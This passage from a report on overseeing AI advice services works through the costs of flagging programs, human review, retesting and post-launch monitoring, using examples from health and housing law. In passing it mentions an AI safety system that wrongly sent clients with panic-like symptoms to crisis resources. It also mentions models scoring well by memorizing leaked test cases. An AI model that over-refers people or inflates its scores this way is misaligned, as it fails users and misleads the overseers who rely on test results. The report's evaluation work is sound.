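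The assumption that the flagged tenth holds 60% of the errors is optimistic. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that therapy clients used between sessions in 352,649 conversations. A language model scored every conversation. Clinicians then read a subset, prioritizing safety alerts and giving extra attention to low-scoring and unusually long conversations. They confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. With that ratio, the advice service's flagged tenth would hold only 31% of the errors, and the lawyers would catch about 185 of them at $540 each. For the flagged tenth to hold 60%, flagged drafts would have to be 13.5 times as likely to be wrong as the rest. Another service should measure its own ratio, because the ratio of four describes general quality rather than serious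 errors, and three of the paper's five authors work for the company that runs the coach.

Grow Therapy also has clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline. This is necessary, but it is a slow way to learn about rare errors. In the invented case, 500 unflagged replies would contain four or five errors, and a lawyer would notice one or two. The service will learn faster by checking the flagging program, as it would a model judge, against answers that experts have already failed.

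### A weak flagger in one language

That check has to be separate for each language. Suppose a tenth of the service's replies are in Somali, and those 10,000 replies contain 200 errors. The program flags a tenth of the Somali replies, and the service spends $10,000 on reviewing them. If the program finds only 20% of the Somali errors, the lawyers see 40 and catch 12 instead of 36. Somali speakers get a third of the protection for the same spending per reply. The total number of errors caught across the service falls only from 360 to 336, so its managers probably won't notice.

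Williams and colleagues found that, as a judge, MedGemma was more lenient in Kinyarwanda than in English, while GPT-5 was harsher. With one cutoff for both languages, a program based on MedGemma would flag too few Kinyarwanda answers, and one based on GPT-5 would flag too many and use up the reviewers' time. Separate cutoffs would correct the number of flags, but the program could still flag the wrong answers.

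### What checking would cost in Rwanda

Rutunda and colleagues made a similar calculation for Rwanda, which has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the $9.17 that each assessment cost in the study. Rutunda and colleagues conclude that human evaluation is unsustainable as the long-term way to oversee such a service.

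The fee paid for scores on 11 scales, which is more than a safety check needs, so a tenth of it may be about right for a quick read. A flagging program would reduce the bill to about a quarter of the cost of checking everything by hand. Having Claude Opus 4.1 score all 15 million answers at about $0.12 each would cost about $1.8 million, and having doctors check a tenth of them at the reduced fee would cost another $1.4 million.

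### Where the next dollar should go

Testing costs are easier to estimate now that a company has published its own. Shah, Hines and colleagues give figures for Hyperscribe, the note-drafting software in their rubric study, in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). Extracting a test case from a real visit cost about $0.43, and a clinician's rubric cost about $29.50. The rubrics took 919 clinician hours, including training. Once the rubrics were written, testing a new version cost about $3,600 in computing, with a model applying them.

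With two rubrics per case, as in that project, 300 new cases would cost about $18,000. The table compares this with other ways to improve on the advice service's flagged tenth. The figures are assumptions, except for the price of the test cases.

| Change | Cost | Fewer errors reaching users each month |
|---|---|---|
| Review the next most suspicious tenth, if it holds 15% of the errors | $100,000 a month | 90 |
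| Have a second lawyer read the flagged tenth | $100,000 a month | 252 at best |
| Give the first lawyer tools that raise detection from 30% to 40% | The price of the tools | 120 |
| Write 300 test cases that expose the cause of a tenth of all errors, and fix it | $18,000 once, plus the repair | 164 |
| Raise the share of Somali errors flagged from 20% to 60% | Native-written cases, plus the repair | 24 |

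New test cases look like the best buy because the service pays for a repair once and benefits every month, whereas it has to keep paying for review. But the figure of 164 depends on the cases revealing faults that staff can fix. A service that has already tested eviction messages thoroughly may write 300 more cases and learn nothing. Some faults are also hard to describe in a rubric. Hyperscribe's clinicians had particular trouble writing criteria for treatment plans, so experts still need to read some of those plans themselves.

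At $280 per error, catching the 120 extra errors would justify spending about $33,000 a month on better tools, as long as the service has measured the improvement with planted errors instead of relying on the vendor's figure.

The Somali repair ranks last by number of errors. Work on a small language nearly always will, because it costs about as much as the same work on a large one and helps fewer people. A service that only minimised its cost per error would never fund it. A fairer approach is to set a minimum first, for example that no language's share of errors caught may fall below half the overall share, and then spend the rest of the budget where it catches the most errors. The service should also give more weight to errors that could lead to someone losing their home, since the formula counts every serious error equally.

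### Why a second reviewer may add little

The table's figure of 252 errors is based on the assumption that the second lawyer catches 30% of the errors the first one missed. Suppose instead that half of the errors are fairly obvious, and each lawyer notices 60% of those, while the other half are omissions that neither notices. Each lawyer still catches 30% overall, but together they catch only 42%. The second lawyer then catches another 144 errors, at about $690 each.

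Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, make the same argument about a clinician and a language model that check each other. They cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance, probably because some inputs are harder for everyone. An unclear message from a tenant could likewise confuse two lawyers in the same way.

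A second reader who sees the first reader's answer is even less independent. In 58 sampled cases from a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model answered after the clinician, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

One proposal is for each hospital to record the clinician's and the model's judgments separately on the same cases and count how often both are wrong. In an invented example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the audit both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. Under this proposal, the hospital could reject a clinician-model pair if its shared errors exceed, say, 1.2 times the number expected by chance.

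The drawback is that this takes many cases. By their own calculation, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Very few organisations can establish the right answer for 20,000 cases.

Planting errors is a cheaper way to find out. The service could mix the same 100 faulty drafts into both lawyers' ordinary work and count how many of the 70 or so that the first lawyer misses are caught by the second. If she catches about 21, a second reading is worth roughly what the table suggests, but if she catches only seven, the money would be better spent elsewhere. A second reader with different knowledge, such as a Somali-speaking adviser, will probably catch more of the errors the first lawyer misses than another lawyer with the same training would.

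### When to retest

Test results apply to one version of a system, the kinds of message it was tested on, and the rules in force at the time. The housing office should therefore decide in advance which changes will require a retest.

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or data source | Run the whole test set before switching, with the pass mark already set |
| New users or languages | Test the new slice, and the flagging program on it, before opening the service to them |
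| Change in the law | Correct the answer key, then rerun every case that relied on the old rule |
| Serious incident | Return similar replies to full review and test variants of the message that caused it |
| Scores near the ceiling | Write harder cases and keep the old ones to catch relapses |
| Signs that test items have leaked | Retest on unpublished cases and retire the leaked ones |

A new model can affect a system's performance more than anything the office's staff do. Hyperscribe's first four versions had median scores of 83% to 84%, despite changes to the prompts and the data format. The fifth used newer models and scored 95%. An update can also make a system worse, at least in some languages or uses. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating every update as a formal change, with validation criteria set beforehand, documented approval and the ability to return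 to the old version. The housing office can do this only if its contract lets it choose when to switch. Amoei and colleagues want a new audit after every material version change or safety signal, but acknowledge that this will be hardest where vendors update often.

Performance can also drift when nobody has changed the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, coding and incoming data among the causes. For the housing office, a large rent increase might bring in a kind of message that its test set barely covers.

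Waiting for proof of harm would take too long. *Validation is not enough*, which covers tools that predict illness, notes that a hospital typically needs days or weeks to confirm whether a patient had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but can see missing data and the number of alerts much sooner. The office likewise may not learn that a reply about a hearing was wrong until after the hearing, but it can check every week how many drafts the program flags, how many the lawyers rewrite and which languages tenants use. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to run the test set. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also includes software updates, error rates, results for subgroups and clinicians' overrides in its plan for monitoring under Article 72. Slow changes may go unnoticed, so the office should also retest on a schedule, perhaps every three months.

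### Tests that have become too easy

When most answers get full marks, a test can no longer distinguish between good systems. Hyperscribe's last three versions had median scores of 94.7%, 94.8% and 94.3%. One of them used smaller models for the simpler steps, which reduced costs by an estimated 20% to 30% without a measurable loss of quality. There may well have been no loss, but a cheaper model can match a better one on easy cases and do worse on hard ones, so the developers would need to test harder cases to be sure.

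There can still be errors to fix when the median is high. A quarter of the notes from those three versions scored about 80% or less. Before replacing a test set, the office should read the remaining failures. If most of them are mistakes in the answer key, the set can be replaced. If they are real errors about evictions, the office should write more cases like them.

### Tests that have leaked

A model that has trained on the test cases may score well because it memorized them. To check, the office can write new cases of the same kind and compare the scores. Suppose a system gets 90% on 200 published cases and 78% on 200 new ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the new cases may be harder. The office can find out by running both sets on an older model whose training ended before the first set was published. A similar gap on the older model means the new cases are harder. If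 the older model does equally well on both sets, it is more likely that the newer system trained on the published cases.

Test cases can also leak without being published. An office that sends them to a vendor's model gives the vendor the questions, so the contract should bar the vendor from training on them. Staff can leak a case that the system failed by pasting it into the system's prompt as an example of what to do.

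### Turning live errors into test cases

Reviewers see errors that the test writers did not anticipate. Grow Therapy's psychologists base their test scenarios on patterns from real conversations. In one scenario, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that she is taking more than her prescribed dose of a medicine. At Hyperscribe, a clinician reported that a note had recorded the problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. Staff traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote those instructions and changed the speech recognition software.

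For the housing office, the process might go like this:

1. The lawyer who finds the error records what the reply should have contained and which rule it depends on.
2. Someone removes the personal details but keeps the tenant's spelling, order and digressions.
3. Staff run the message several times on the current system to confirm that it still fails.
4. They write a few variants, including one so similar that it might trigger the same response but needs a different one.
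5. They set some variants aside, fix the system and run the whole test set, because a repair can break something else.

The fourth step prevents overcorrection. Grow Therapy's reviewers found that its safety system was unnecessarily sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. A test set containing only emergencies would not have revealed this problem, because every referral would have been correct. The company adjusted the thresholds and then checked that the system still detected genuine concerns.

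Keeping the tenant's own wording is worth the effort. When Hyperscribe's clinicians had to guess whether a consultation was real or written by a model, they recognised 86% of the model-written ones. The language in those was too polished, and the speakers never interrupted each other.

Every case that enters the test set this way is one the system has failed, so the system's score will drop even if the system hasn't changed. The office should number each edition of the test set and compare versions of the system only on cases that the editions share. Live review also biases the selection, because it supplies only the errors that reviewers noticed. The office can offset this by having two lawyers read a small random sample slowly, with the tenant's file open, and add the omissions they find to the test set.

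A drop in complaints is weak evidence that a repair worked. Over three months, error reports fell from 79% to 30% of the feedback on Hyperscribe, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. These changes are consistent with improvement, and the test scores rose too. But there were only 107 comments, and clinicians who are tired of reporting the same fault may stop.

### Whether anyone keeps checking after launch

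An unconfirmed statistic suggests that most of this work never happens. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The blog post neither names the review nor links to it, so readers can't check how the review chose the studies or what it counted as a formal mechanism.

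Even if the count is right, it doesn't support Yesil's stronger claim that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live, because a study can omit oversight that did take place. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of how developers involve clinical staff, found that published accounts were inconsistent and often selective. Grow Therapy and Hyperscribe's developer describe using clinicians' findings after launch, although companies with a good process are more likely to publish it.

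Better-documented sources do suggest that monitoring is limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on monitoring in live use. The strongest evidence came from a few studies, mainly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology. *From Algorithm to Bedside* asserts that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and that such work is rarely funded, but gives no count. An Australian policy roadmap from the healthcare AI alliance AAAiH (2026) called for immediate priority and resources for monitoring AI in routine use.

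Money for checking is easiest to get before launch, while managers still need the safeguards in order to approve the system, so the housing office should budget for the first year's review hours, four scheduled retests and a reserve for unplanned ones in the same budget as the system.
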